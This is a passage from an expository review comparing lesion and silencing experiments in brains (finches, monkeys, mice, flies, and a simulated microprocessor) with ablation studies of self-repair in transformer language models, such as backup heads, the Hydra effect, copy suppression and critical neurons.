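To find out why the results differed, the team turned to zebra finches, whose brain circuits for song are better understood. A region called Nif sends signals to another called HVC, which is essential for song. After a permanent lesion of Nif on both sides, finches resumed singing two days later, and their songs were much as before. When the researchers instead silenced Nif with muscimol, the birds sang within about 20 minutes but produced unstructured sounds like those of young birds, similar to the song of finches without HVC. An injection just above Nif, closer to HVC, had no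 effect, so the drug leaking into HVC did not explain the result.

Otchy and colleagues then recorded from HVC while destroying Nif on one side of the brain. They destroyed most of it in four of 11 birds. Activity in HVC fell sharply at once, and some of the birds' first songs afterward were badly degraded. HVC's resting activity recovered over several hours, and the songs were back to normal by the second day. HVC's activity during song had changed more in birds that had lost more of Nif.

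In a computer model of HVC, a signal passed along a chain of neurons, and input from Nif helped each neuron reach its firing threshold. Without that input, the signal slowed and often died out. After the model's neurons adjusted their sensitivity to restore their usual activity, the signal could travel along the chain again. If this explanation is right, HVC could produce the song by itself, but not while it was adapting to the sudden loss of input.

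Nif seems to be necessary for song in the hours after it falls silent, but not two days later. In the Nature news article, reprinted by Scientific American, Ölveczky said that techniques such as optogenetics may show that a circuit can perform a function without showing that it normally does. Karl Deisseroth, a pioneer of optogenetics, was not surprised by the discrepancy, because the brain works on several time scales and any one manipulation may reveal only part of how it works.

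A lesion can mislead more than temporary silencing, because other parts of the brain have time to take over. An experimenter who waits a week after the lesion may miss a real contribution. The two methods can even lead to opposite conclusions about whether a region helps or hinders a behavior. *Methods matter* (Bell and Bultitude, 2018) cites studies of the frontal eye field, a region at the front of the brain that helps control eye movements. People with permanent damage there are worse at suppressing unwanted eye movements, but people became better at it when researchers temporarily disrupted the region with magnetic pulses.

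### Double lesions and recovery from the other side

If two parts can do the same job, losing either one may have little lasting effect. Bell and Bultitude give an example from monkeys' *saccades*, the quick jumps the eyes make between points. The frontal eye field and the superior colliculus, a structure in the midbrain, both connect directly to the brainstem circuits that move the eyes, and electrically stimulating either one triggers a saccade. A monkey that loses one of them has trouble making saccades only for a while, but losing both causes a lasting deficit.

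This resembles the earlier circuit with two interchangeable routes, in which the behavior fails only when both are off. But the two routes seem less independent than the lesions imply. When researchers temporarily silenced the superior colliculus with an anesthetic and then stimulated the frontal eye field, no saccade followed in about half the cases, and in the rest the eyes landed in unusually variable places.

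Bell and Bultitude infer that either structure can compensate for the loss of the other, but only after the brain has had time to reorganize. The finch experiments suggest that suddenly silencing the superior colliculus may instead disturb the brainstem circuits that both structures use. In either case, a single temporary intervention would exaggerate how much saccades depend on the superior colliculus in the long run.

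A double lesion can also give a false impression of redundancy. In an early experiment on monkeys' memory for objects, removing either the hippocampus or the amygdala caused only mild problems, while removing both caused severe ones. Each structure seemed able to compensate for the loss of the other. However, surgeons could not remove both by suction without damaging the nearby cortex. Later lesions of that cortex alone impaired memory in a similar way, and chemical injections that destroyed the hippocampus and amygdala but spared the cortex caused no impairment on the task. The severe impairment after the combined operation therefore came from the damage to the cortex.

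Recovery can be much faster than after a lesion if the intervention is brief and leaves a partner region intact. The anterior lateral motor cortex (ALM), a premotor region on each side of the mouse brain, prepares movements. *Activity map of a cortico-cerebellar loop underlying motor planning* describes it as necessary for planning and starting licks in a particular direction. In a common task, a mouse receives a cue, waits, and then licks to the left or right. *Probing Cortical Activity During Head-Fixed Behavior* reports that silencing the ALM on one side during the wait biases the mouse toward licking on the silenced side.

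Li and colleagues (2016) found that preparatory activity returns when silencing of the anterior lateral motor cortex (ALM) on one side ends. *Cerebellar Contribution to Preparatory Activity in Motor Neocortex* attributes this recovery to the ALM on the other side. Later parts of a transformer can offset the loss of earlier ones in a loosely similar way.

The cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain, also contributes to this activity. *Cerebellar Contribution* reports that disrupting the cerebellum's output changed preparatory activity in the ALM, but the activity quickly returned. The researchers suspected that the other side of the brain had restored it, as in the earlier experiment, so they disrupted the cerebellum on both sides, and the activity still returned. Finding one backup therefore doesn't rule out others, and the researchers suggest that other regions may keep track of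 the relevant information and use it to restart the activity.

### Permissive and instructive roles

After their experiments on rats and finches, Otchy and colleagues proposed distinguishing two roles for brain regions. Quintana, Bounds and colleagues (2023), in *Dissociating instructive from permissive roles of brain circuits*, define an *instructive* region as one that supplies essential information for a task. A *permissive* region supplies no such information, but other regions depend on it in the short term, for example because its steady signals keep them sensitive enough to work. In the finches, Nif was permissive for song. Biologists use similar terms for causes in development, but this definition concerns the information a region supplies, not how many different outcomes it can select.

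Silencing either a permissive or an instructive region can break a behavior, so a single break can't distinguish them. Recovery after a permanent lesion can't distinguish them either. *What can we learn from inactivation studies?* notes the argument that such recovery indicates a permissive region. But an animal could also recover from losing an instructive region by using information from somewhere else.

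Quintana and colleagues designed a three-stage test to separate these possibilities. They silence a region briefly on some trials, then keep it silent for whole sessions so that the animal can adapt, and finally return to brief silencing. The expected results are:

| Role of the region | Brief silencing | Continuous silencing | Brief silencing again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permissive | Impairs performance | Performance recovers | Little or no effect |
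| Instructive, with a backup | Impairs performance | Performance recovers | Impairs performance |

If the region is permissive, the other regions should have adjusted to working without it by the third stage. If the animal usually gets its information from the region, it should rely on the region again once it is available, and fail when the region suddenly goes silent.

Quintana and colleagues applied the test to the primary visual cortex of 13 mice that had learned to report faint visual patterns. Silencing the region on a third of trials severely impaired their performance. On the first full day of continuous silencing, the mice performed about as well as they previously had without silencing. When brief silencing resumed, the impairment returned. The team concluded that this region normally instructs the behavior, but that mice can use other regions when they have to.

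The mice began each session of continuous silencing about as well as they had finished the previous one. This is evidence against the objection that the other regions adjusted during continuous silencing and then quickly lost the adjustment. The mice's visual cortex worked normally between sessions, so such a loss should also have occurred overnight, and the mice would then have started each session badly and improved as it went on.

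The silencing was also incomplete, with continuous light reducing the region's activity by about 76%, so the mice might have learned to use what remained. Lesions provide some evidence against this, because seven mice that had lost the region entirely also regained much of their ability within about a week. Their recovery was partial, but the lesions had also caused many neurons to die in the visual part of the thalamus, which relays signals from the eyes. Quintana and colleagues could not tell from the lesions alone whether the remaining deficit came from the missing cortex or from the damage to the thalamus.

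### A microprocessor with known wiring

Neuroscientists can rarely check their conclusions against a complete account of how a brain works. *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (Jonas and Kording, 2017) therefore tested neuroscience methods on the MOS 6502 processor, which engineers understand completely. The Apple I computer and the Atari game console used this chip or a nearly identical one. A simulation of the chip reproduces the behavior of its 3,510 main transistors (electronic switches) accurately enough to run old video games.

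Jonas and Kording disabled transistors one at a time and checked whether the processor could still start *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*. Removing any one of 1,565 transistors had no effect on any game, while removing any one of 1,560 others stopped all three from starting. At most 385 transistors stopped only one or two games when removed, and some of these stopped only one.

A neuroscientist who found a neuron with such a specific effect might call it the neuron for that behavior. Jonas and Kording joke that there may be a "Donkey Kong transistor", then explain that the name would be grossly misleading because transistors carry out simple operations, such as part of an addition, and none is specialized for a game. A transistor could be necessary for only one of three games because only that game happens to use a particular operation while starting up, and a fourth game might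 use the same operation.

Removing any one of 1,560 transistors stops all three games, including *Donkey Kong*, so each game needs at least 1,560 parts. Here the large number of minimal breaks is evidence that many parts produce the behavior. Someone who knew about only one of these breaks might guess that the game depends on very little.

The 1,565 transistors that seemed dispensable are harder to interpret. Some may serve operations that none of the three games used, and others may have backups that only disabling several transistors at once would reveal.

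Jonas and Kording suggest that lesions would be more informative if the processor repeated a single operation, such as the same sum, at every step. Transistors whose removal stopped the operation would then be more clearly connected to it. Jonas and Kording doubt that neuroscientists can often isolate an operation this way, because even simple animal behaviors combine attention, perception and movement. They also acknowledge that brains differ from processors in important ways, including their ability to adapt to damage, which makes brain lesions harder to interpret.

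### Activating command-like neurons

Lesions leave open whether a part can produce a behavior, and stimulation experiments appear to answer that question. Activating as few as two neurons can make a fruit fly walk or groom itself. Researchers reserve the term *command neuron* for a neuron that is both necessary and sufficient for a behavior, and call a neuron *command-like* if they have shown only that activating it is sufficient (Braun, Hurtak and colleagues, 2024, *Descending networks transform command signals into population motor control*).

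These cells belong to a group of about 1,300 *descending neurons*, which connect a fly's brain to its nerve cord, the counterpart of a spinal cord. Many descending neurons are active when a fly walks naturally, so it was unclear how activating just two could produce walking. Braun and colleagues activated three kinds of command-like neuron with light while recording from other descending neurons. In each case, many more descending neurons became active than in control flies.

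Artificial stimulation might have caused this by making the cells fire unusually strongly, so the researchers compared the activity with that in the same flies when they performed the behavior naturally. The patterns were largely similar for walking backward. When the flies walked forward under stimulation, a small group of neurons that had been silent during natural walking became strongly active, though most others behaved similarly. The recruitment also persisted after the team cut the connections to the nerve cord, so links within the brain were enough to cause it.

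A complete wiring map of a fly's brain showed direct connections from the command-like neurons to other descending neurons. To test whether the behaviors needed this wider network, the researchers removed the flies' heads. A headless fly can live for hours if someone seals its neck, and light can still activate the severed axons that run into its nerve cord. The axons can no longer recruit other descending neurons through the brain. The results for five flies of each kind were:

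| Neurons activated | Direct partners among descending neurons | Intact fly | Headless fly |
|---|---|---|---|
| DNp09 (2 cells) | 32 | Walks forward | Contracts its abdomen |
| aDN2 (2 cells) | 23 | Grooms its antennae | Moves its front legs toward its neck |
| MDN (4 cells) | 14 | Walks backward | Walks backward |

The headless flies could still walk backward, so removing the head had not simply paralyzed them. Braun and colleagues proposed that neurons with many partners need the network to produce their behavior, while those with few partners do not. They used the wiring map to make predictions for nine more sets of neurons, and the experimental results matched. For example, stimulating a type called DNb02, which has 20 partners, made intact flies turn, but headless flies only bent their front legs. Stimulating DNg14, which contacts no other descending neurons, made the abdomen dip and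 vibrate whether or not the fly had a head.

Removing the head is a crude way to disconnect a network, because it also removes the rest of the brain and the brain's sensory input. Using light to silence many of the descending neurons instead made the flies groom, which obscured the behaviors under study. The neurons with more partners also tended to produce more complicated movements, so these movements may need other parts of the brain as well as the recruited descending neurons.

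Two DNp09 cells are sufficient for forward walking in an intact fly, where they can recruit dozens of other cells, but not in a headless one. The MDN cells can produce backward walking without the brain, but they still rely on circuits in the nerve cord to coordinate the legs.

### Grobstein's rule

The neuroscientist Paul Grobstein concluded from such experiments that lesions can prove a circuit adequate to support a behavior, but not necessary for it (quoted in Seghier and Price, 2023, *Interpreting and validating complexity and causality in lesion-symptom prognoses*). If an animal still performs the behavior after a lesion, whatever remains is adequate. If the behavior disappears, the lesion may have disrupted a distant circuit that can produce the behavior.

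Grobstein built on the work of Karl Lashley, who had observed that animals with brain lesions often regained a lost behavior when he changed the sensory input or the setting. Some even regained it after a further lesion. A further lesion can't supply missing circuitry, so the circuits needed for the behavior must have survived the original damage but been unable to produce it.

The rule applies well to the early Mauthner cell experiments. Fish could still escape rapidly without the cell body, which proved that the rest of their nervous system was adequate for fast escapes. The mistake was to assume that what remained did not include a working Mauthner axon.

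Seghier and Price think Grobstein was right about cases where a lesion's effects change with time or context, or where individuals use different circuits for the same task. For example, someone can remember that two things belong together either by merging them into a single item or by recalling them separately. *How to Characterize the Function of a Brain Region* suggests that the second strategy is more likely to involve the hippocampus. Damage there could therefore impair one person on a memory test but not another who reaches the same answers by a different method.

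But they argue that researchers can sometimes establish necessity, such as when the link between a lesion and a deficit doesn't change over time or vary between individuals. The Mauthner cell nearly meets these conditions. The fastest escapes disappeared once the initial segment was gone, the effect was still present in adults five months later, and each fish's intact side showed that the rest of its escape system worked. Nif doesn't meet them, because finches sang normally again within days. Seghier and Price ask whether a region should be called necessary if the deficit lasts only until other circuits adapt.

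Some researchers prefer the word "critical" because people tend to read too much into "necessary". Showing that one region is necessary doesn't show that other regions are unnecessary. For example, if losing one part of a fish's escape circuit ends its fastest escapes, losing another essential part could end them too.

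## Self-repair after ablations in transformers

Language models can also keep a behavior after losing the parts that normally produce it. A finch takes about two days to recover its song, but a transformer can compensate within a single forward pass, with no change to its weights. Researchers can study this much more closely than in a brain because they can read and reset every activation.

### Backup heads in GPT-2 Small

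Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, found the first known example of self-repair in GPT-2 Small, a language model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each. They gave it unfinished sentences in which one of two people hands something to the other. In one, Mary and John visit a store and John gives a drink to someone, so the next word should be "Mary". They measured performance by subtracting the wrong name's *logit* (the model's score for a possible next token) from the right name's. The difference averaged 3.56, and the right name scored higher 99.3% of the time.

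Three *name mover heads* in the later layers attend to the right name and copy it to the output. The researchers ablated all three by replacing each head's output with its average over similar sentences about three unrelated people. The logit difference fell by only 5%, though they had expected the model to fail.

When they searched again for heads that directly raised the right name's logit, they found new ones. They called the eight strongest *backup name mover heads*. Before the ablation, four of these had behaved much like weak name movers. The others had done different things, such as copying both names equally.

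*Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu et al., 2026) measured the change more closely. On its prompts, ablating the name movers lowered the logit difference from 2.57 to 2.29, while the backup heads' combined contribution rose from 0.57 to 1.68. Ablating both groups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects. To confirm that the backups caused the recovery, the researchers held them at their usual outputs while ablating the name movers, and the logit difference fell by a further 0.57.

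Gong and colleagues also proved that a completely dormant backup can be indistinguishable from an irrelevant component while the model is intact. Both can have the same activation, and ablating either one alone may change nothing. They therefore ablate each candidate twice, once with the primary heads in place and once without them, and measure how much its effect grows. This method ranked a known backup above another head about 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that used only the intact model. When they replaced the primary heads in this test with other sets of three heads whose removal did similar damage, the figure fell to about 40%, so the method was detecting backups for the primary heads rather than a general response to damage.

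### Direct, indirect and total effects

To describe such cases precisely, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, separated three effects of changing a component's output from $z$ to $z'$. Let $Y$ be the logit of interest on a given prompt, and let $M(z)$ be the outputs of all the later components when the first component outputs $z$. The effects are:

$$\text{Total} = Y(z', M(z')) - Y(z, M(z))$$

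$$\text{Direct} = Y(z', M(z)) - Y(z, M(z))$$

$$\text{Indirect} = Y(z, M(z')) - Y(z, M(z))$$

An ordinary ablation measures a component's total effect. The researcher replaces the component's output and lets the model run, so every later component computes its output from the altered residual stream. To measure the direct effect, the researcher must hold the later components at the outputs they produce without the ablation.

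In a transformer, researchers can calculate a component's direct effect without a second run. Components add their outputs to the residual stream, so researchers can convert one component's contribution into logits with the model's final rescaling step held fixed. Under the same condition, the total effect is the sum of the direct and indirect effects. If removing a head directly lowers a logit by 2 and later components respond by raising it by 1.5, the ablation lowers the logit by only 0.5.

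McGrath and colleagues found that, for most prompts and layers, the total loss from an ablation was smaller than the direct loss, even though an ablation might also disrupt later components that use the missing output.

### The Hydra effect

"The Hydra Effect" studied a 32-layer, 7-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family as it completed 1,209 factual prompts, such as one about which sport Honus Wagner played. The researchers ablated one attention or MLP layer at a time by replacing its output with its output on each of 15 other prompts in turn. Before and after each ablation, they recorded every layer's direct contribution to the logit of the model's preferred answer.

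In one example, ablating attention layer 18 made attention layer 20 contribute much more, while the other attention layers hardly changed. The researchers named this the *Hydra effect*, after the monster that grew new heads when someone cut one off. In the intact model, many of the later MLPs lowered the leading answer's logit, an effect the researchers call *erasure*. After the ablation, these MLPs lowered it less.

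At layer 23, compensation explained 92% of the variance in the downstream changes. This means that later layers predictably made up for more on prompts where the ablation removed more, not that they restored 92% of the loss. In the middle layers, where the effects were strongest, the responses restored about 70% of the lost logit. By layer 23, nearly all of the compensation came from MLPs erasing less, and very little came from other attention layers.

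Early layers had large total effects but almost no direct effect, because later layers depend on what they compute. Judging components by their direct effects alone would therefore make these layers look unimportant.

McGrath and colleagues used a toy model to show how an ablation can leave the output unchanged. A component $x$ copies an input $u$, and a second component $f$ adds its own contribution:

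$$x = u, \qquad y = x + f(x, u)$$

In the erasure version, $f = -x$. In the self-repair version, $f$ is 0 while $x$ equals $u$, and $u$ otherwise. With $u = 5$, the outputs are:

| Version | Intact output | Output with $x$ set to 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Erasure | 5 − 5 = 0 | 0 + 0 = 0 |
| Self-repair | 5 + 0 = 5 | 0 + 5 = 5 |

Setting $x$ to zero has a direct effect of −5 and a total effect of zero in both versions. In the erasure version, $x$ never influences the output, while in the self-repair version it supplies the entire output until someone removes it. The second component can replace $x$ only because it also receives $u$ by another route.

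Erasure in real models is usually partial. Suppose one component adds 1 to a logit and a later one subtracts 0.7 in response, for a net gain of 0.3. Removing the first component also removes the subtraction, so the logit falls by only 0.3. By the usual measure, this counts as 70% self-repair, although no backup component has replaced the missing one. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, call this *anti-erasure*.

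### Repair of single heads

Removing an entire layer is a large intervention, so Rushing and Nanda tested single attention heads in models from the Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama families. They used ordinary text of the kind found in training data, with up to a million tokens per model, and defined self-repair as

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{DE}$$

where $\Delta\text{logit}$ is the measured change in the right token's logit and $\Delta\text{DE}$ is the change in the head's direct effect. Suppose a head contributes 0.5 directly and ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2. The self-repair is then −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3, so the rest of the model has made up three fifths of the loss.

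Self-repair occurred in many later layers of all the models tested, but it was incomplete on average and very noisy. When the same head was ablated, later components might offset almost none of the loss on one token and more than all of it on another, so the model sometimes did better without the head. For some heads with large direct effects, those effects had no clear relationship to the loss from ablation.

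Part of the repair required no response from any head or neuron. Before a model converts the final stream into logits, it divides the stream by a number $S$ that is proportional to the stream's overall size. Removing a head usually makes the stream smaller, so the model divides by a smaller number $S'$ and magnifies whatever is left. For a head in the last layer, with nothing else able to respond, the result is

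$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{DE}$$

If the original logit is 15, the head's direct effect is 0.5 and $S/S'$ is 1.02, the first term adds 0.30 and the second subtracts 0.51. A 2% rescaling therefore reduces the drop in the logit from 0.5 to 0.21. Other tokens' logits are scaled by the same factor, so the rescaling widens the correct token's lead in proportion to its existing size.

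Rushing and Nanda tested how often ablating a last-layer head in a small Pythia model shrank the residual stream, using the 2% of tokens where the head contributed most. The stream shrank on 91% of these tokens when they replaced the head's output with its output on other text, 99% when they used its average output, and 100% when they used zero. Across models, normalization offset around 30% of a head's direct effect on average. They consider this figure rough, partly because they clipped each token's value to between 0 and 100%.

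A few MLP neurons also did a large share of the repair. In Llama-7B, which has 11,008 neurons per layer, the most helpful neuron in the last layer often offset at least a tenth of the ablated head's direct effect. Many of the neurons that responded most had been lowering the right token's logit and lowered it less after the ablation. The neurons involved changed from prompt to prompt. In a test on a smaller model, no neuron was among the ten most helpful on more than 16% of tokens.

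### Copy suppression

Some attention heads also lower the logit of a token that earlier components favor. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) studies one such head in GPT-2 Small. Given "All's fair in love and", earlier components tend to predict a repeat of "love". The head attends to the earlier "love" and lowers its logit, which makes "war" more likely. When the researchers removed everything the head did except this kind of suppression, 76.9% of its effect on the model's predictions remained across a large collection of ordinary text.

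In the sentence about Mary and John, the name movers copy "Mary", and two suppression heads then lower the logit of this correct answer in the same way, though not by enough to change the model's output. Ablating the name movers removes the prediction that the suppression heads respond to, so they lower "Mary" less. This weaker suppression accounted for 39% of the self-repair among later heads.

Backup heads respond in the opposite way. They attend less to a name when the name movers are copying it, and more when the name movers are not. The mechanisms so far are:

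| Mechanism | In the intact model | After an ablation |
|---|---|---|
| Backup heads | Attend less to the right name | Attend to it more and raise its logit |
| Copy-suppression heads | Lower the right name's logit | Lower it less |
| Erasure neurons | Lower the leading token's logit | Lower it less |
| Final normalization | Divides the stream by its size | Divides by a smaller number |

Of these, only backup heads do the missing component's job. The word "repair" can therefore suggest more redundancy than a model has.

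### Switches and proportional responses

An ablation compares only two states, so it can't distinguish a component that switches on when another fails from one that always responds in proportion to the other's output. In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) used graded changes to test for this difference in four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters as they judged whether statements were true or false. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for slightly more than half of the margin between the right verdict and the wrong one.

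The researchers set these core neurons to different points on a scale called $\lambda$. At $\lambda = 1$ a neuron has its normal activation, and at $\lambda = -1$ it has the activation from a matching statement with the opposite answer. They then measured how much each later unit $r$ contributed to the verdict and found that it roughly followed a straight line:

$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r \lambda$$

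Of 81 later units, 68 had a slope $\gamma_r$ reliably different from zero. The slope was negative for 52 of these, so they supported the verdict more, or opposed it less, as the core's signal weakened. Lines fitted at $\lambda = 1$, 0 and −1 also predicted the results at the half-steps fairly well. Ahmad and colleagues concluded that these units respond to the core all the time, not only when it is ablated, and that ablation reveals this response.

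Their scale also shows a problem with ordinary ablations. Suppose a core neuron's activation is 3 for a true statement and 1 for its false counterpart. The midpoint is 2, so an activation of 0 corresponds to $\lambda = -2$. A researcher who sets the neuron to zero to remove its signal has pushed it well past its value for the false statement. If the two activations were 3 and −3, zero would be neutral. Zeroing a neuron can therefore be a much stronger intervention on one prompt than on another.

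Ahmad and colleagues propose this as a single explanation of self-repair, but their main evidence comes from one task. They also selected units whose weights promote or suppress words such as "true" and "wrong", so the proportion with negative slopes may not be typical. In GPT-2 Small's name task, seven of the ten heads they could test fitted the pattern. A backup head that contributed a little in the intact model and more after an ablation would also have a negative slope. The results are evidence against a mechanism that turns on only after an ablation, but models may still have redundant heads.

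They found that normalization explained at most 4.5% of the response, far less than the roughly 30% that Rushing and Nanda found. A difference between the experiments could explain the gap, because setting a neuron to its value for the opposite answer does not necessarily shrink the residual stream.

### Repair in larger models

How much a model repairs can depend on its size. Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, broke the loss from an ablation into parts:

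$$H = D - R - B - N$$

$H$ is the fall in the correct name's lead, and $D$ is the direct contribution that the ablation removed. $R$ is the gain from weaker copy suppression, $B$ is the net response of all other heads and MLPs, and $N$ is the effect of normalization. When ten heads were ablated in GPT-2 XL, a larger version of GPT-2, $R$ restored 0.32 logits, $B$ restored 0.51 and $N$ restored 0.14, for a total of 0.97.

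They then compared Pythia models of different sizes, which learned from the same data in the same order. They ablated enough heads in each to remove about 0.8 logits from the right name's lead. In a further test, they also held selected backup heads and the copy-suppression heads at their usual outputs:

| Parameters | Direct contribution removed | Loss with normal responses | Loss with responses blocked |
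|---|---|---|---|
| 410 million | 0.80 | −0.07 | 0.73 |
| 2.8 billion | 0.89 | 0.48 | 1.77 |
| 12 billion | 0.85 | 0.58 | 1.02 |

The smallest model more than made up for the ablation, so the right name's lead slightly increased. In the largest model, the lead fell by more than two thirds of the amount removed. Judging by the losses alone, someone might conclude that the smallest model hardly used these heads, although they had contributed nearly as much as those in the largest.

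The difference arises partly because the smallest model normally subtracts about 1.1 logits through copy suppression, compared with 0.2 in the largest, so an ablation can remove more suppression. The largest model still has useful backups. Blocking the selected ones increased its loss by 0.30 logits, even though the net response of all its remaining heads was only 0.07. Changes in other heads may have partly canceled the backups' contribution, but the researchers did not test this.

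Storing the heads' weights at lower precision, a common way to make models cheaper to run, produced the same pattern. The share of the direct loss that reached the output rose from 55% in the smallest model to 91% in the largest. All these comparisons used one task with template sentences, so they don't show that larger models are more fragile in general.

### Removing whole layers

Models can often tolerate the loss of an entire layer. *Spontaneous Context Restoration* (Garg and Beck, 2026) cites a 2024 result by Lad and colleagues that deleting or swapping middle layers left 72% to 95% of a model's predictions unchanged. But removing several layers together can do more harm than the sum of their separate effects. According to *No Free Swap* (2026), removing one of three layers from the 24-layer GPT-2 Medium raised its perplexity by 5.1%, 5.4% or 6.5%, depending on the layer. Removing all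 three raised it by 22.3%, more than the 17.0% total of the separate increases.

Ye (2026), in *Hidden Heroes and Gradient Bloats*, found a much larger gap in transformers trained to reverse or sort sequences. Ablating a group of apparently unimportant early components together did 14 times as much damage as expected from ablating each one separately.

Researchers disagree about which layers are redundant. *Post-LayerNorm Is Back* (2026) reports tests on two 80-layer models with 70 and 72 billion parameters. Removing the first layer raised perplexity above 10,000. Among the other layers, removing a deeper one did more damage than removing a shallower one. In *Measuring the Redundancy of Decoder Layers in SpeechLLMs* (2026), deeper blocks of layers looked the most removable, except those that included the last layer.

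These conclusions come from different models and different measures. The first is based on perplexity after removing one layer. The second is based on how little a block of layers changes the direction of the stream, but a small change of direction could still greatly affect the output. *Rethinking Layer Redundancy* (2026) argues that redundancy depends on the data and the objective that researchers use to judge the loss, so it isn't a fixed property of a model.

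A layer that seems redundant on multiple-choice questions may be essential for writing a working program, so the choice of task matters. In *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning* (2026), removing certain single layers from models with 7 or 8 billion parameters sharply reduced their scores in mathematics and programming, although classification scores are relatively robust to such removals.

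### Two mistakes in reading an ablation

Because of self-repair, we can't conclude that a component was unused just because removing it does little harm. The name movers in GPT-2 Small normally supply much of the correct name's lead, yet removing all three reduces that lead by only 5%. Similarly, Wang and colleagues found that the model still performed the task well when any single MLP after the first layer was removed, but failed when all of them were.

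Breaking a behavior by removing a component also doesn't prove that the component contributed most to it. Suppose the right answer leads by 1.5 logits. Head A adds 3, head B adds 2, and other components subtract 3.5. When a researcher removes A, later components make up 2.5 of the loss, and the right answer still leads by 1. When the researcher removes B, nothing compensates, and the right answer falls behind by 0.5. Judging by these ablations, the researcher would call B necessary and A dispensable, although A contributes 50% more than B.

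Self-repair makes a small breaking change weaker evidence that a behavior is shallow. In a self-repairing network, a search for the smallest ablation that breaks a behavior will tend to find parts without backups, because the network compensates for the loss of the others. A short list of critical parts may therefore omit much of what normally produces the behavior.

Ablations are still useful for finding important components. Rushing and Nanda point out that a few components matter far more than the rest, so incomplete repair usually leaves enough of an effect to detect them. Ablations are most likely to miss components of borderline importance, and those in narrow tasks where repair happens to be complete. It is also unclear how important a fully repaired head "truly" is, since its direct effect and its total effect measure different things.

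### Why repair occurs

It is puzzling that training produces backups for heads, since nobody removes heads from a language model in normal use. Wang and colleagues suspected that the backups in GPT-2 Small came from *dropout*, a training method that randomly disables parts of a network and so trains it to work without them. Dropout may have encouraged those backups, but self-repair doesn't require it. McGrath and colleagues found self-repair in a model trained without dropout, and McDougall and colleagues found a weaker form of copy suppression in Pythia models, which were also trained without it.

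McGrath and colleagues suggested that training updates occasionally break a component, a "natural dropout" under which networks with backups do better. They did not test this conjecture.

Self-repair may also be a side effect of mechanisms that are useful for other reasons. Normalization keeps the residual stream at a manageable scale. Copy suppression may prevent overconfidence. McDougall and colleagues found that removing one suppression head's direct effect changed GPT-2 Small from slightly overconfident to slightly underconfident. Rushing and Nanda warn that ablations can put a network into states that no real input would produce, and some apparent repair may be an artifact of those states.

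One broader explanation of self-repair is the *iterative inference hypothesis*. On this view, the residual stream contains a draft of the answer, and each layer adds a correction that reduces the remaining error. Several heads in different layers can make the same correction. The first head to make it also removes the signal that the correction is needed. If a researcher ablates that head, the signal remains and a later head responds to it.

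Some evidence fits this account. Backup name movers also copy names in ordinary text, so replacing ablated heads isn't their only function. When Rushing and Nanda gave them the stream that the name movers normally receive, the backup heads began copying names in the original task too. Some heads also contributed less when the researchers added the head's own earlier output to its input, possibly because that output was already present.

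Gupta and colleagues saw a related pattern in the four smaller Pythia models. Partway through the network, the right name's lead rose above its final value, and later layers then reduced it. The researchers suggest that copy suppression develops to correct this overshoot. Copy suppression and the overshoot tended to grow together during training, which is consistent with the idea but doesn't establish that one causes the other.

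Garg and Beck found that transformers can also learn to tolerate corrupted input without training on it. They trained small transformers only on clean number sequences, then corrupted some of the numbers, and the models often still predicted the next number correctly. On average, even ablating all eight heads in a single layer had little effect on this ability. Recovering from bad input differs from recovering from the loss of a component, but a network that combines evidence from many places could do both.

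Iterative inference is less plausible for tasks that require a fixed sequence of different steps, because a later head can't easily redo a step whose output earlier heads needed. Rushing and Nanda informally observed little sign of repair for *induction heads*, which continue a repeated sequence by finding what followed the current token last time, or for the heads that supply them with information about the previous token. Gong and colleagues later tested for repair after removing induction heads and found some evidence of it, but across all the mechanisms they studied, their predictions of which heads would compensate were only slightly better than chance.

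## Critical neurons and successful edits in language models

Language models can often compensate for a lost component, but Qin and colleagues found that each of the 21 models they tested could not function without a small group of neurons. The models came from five families and had between 0.5 and 72 billion parameters. Six of them collapsed when the researchers silenced three neurons, and the most resistant one collapsed only after they silenced 45.

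The researchers ranked neurons by their sensitivity to noise in a 30-token passage from Wikipedia. The score of each neuron $s$ was the average change in its activation $A_s$ over 100 noisy runs:

$$\text{Imp}(s) = \frac{1}{100}\sum_{i=1}^{100}\left|A_s^{\text{clean}} - A_{s,i}^{\text{noisy}}\right|$$

They then silenced neurons in rank order. Most of the critical ones were in the first or last layers, in the step where an MLP compresses its result to the width of the residual stream. The damage varied greatly between models:

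| Model | Neurons silenced | Perplexity before | Perplexity after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-7B | 3 | 10 | 6 × 10²¹ |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 3 | 10 | 22,400 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 7 | 5.4 | 3.9 million |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 45 | 7.4 | 101 |

A model that gave every token the same probability would have a perplexity equal to the size of its vocabulary, typically tens or hundreds of thousands. Gemma's far higher figure means it was confidently predicting the wrong tokens. This extreme rise occurred in the 7-billion-parameter Gemma, although the paper's abstract links it to a 72-billion-parameter model.

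Three of the largest models also scored zero on seven benchmarks, which covered general knowledge, science, mathematics, programming, factual questions and following instructions. Two of the benchmarks didn't require correct answers. One checked whether the output contained anything formatted as code, and the other checked for signs of mathematical reasoning, such as operators or the word "therefore". When asked for the capital of France, Llama-3.3-70B produced a row of backslashes.

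Silencing random neurons did far less damage. In the largest models, perplexity rose only gradually as the researchers silenced up to 1,000 of them. In a Llama model with 1 billion parameters, silencing ten random neurons in an earlier step of the MLPs raised perplexity from 17.920 to 17.922 on average, while silencing the model's four critical neurons raised it to 1.6 million. So the critical neurons are very unusual, but this comparison doesn't show what they do.

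Qin and colleagues also silenced every combination of those four neurons. Losing all four broke the model, but losing any three raised perplexity to no more than 25, so any one of the four was enough to keep the model working. This pattern looks more like redundancy than the tightly coupled circuit the researchers describe, because a circuit that needed all its parts would have failed when it lost one.

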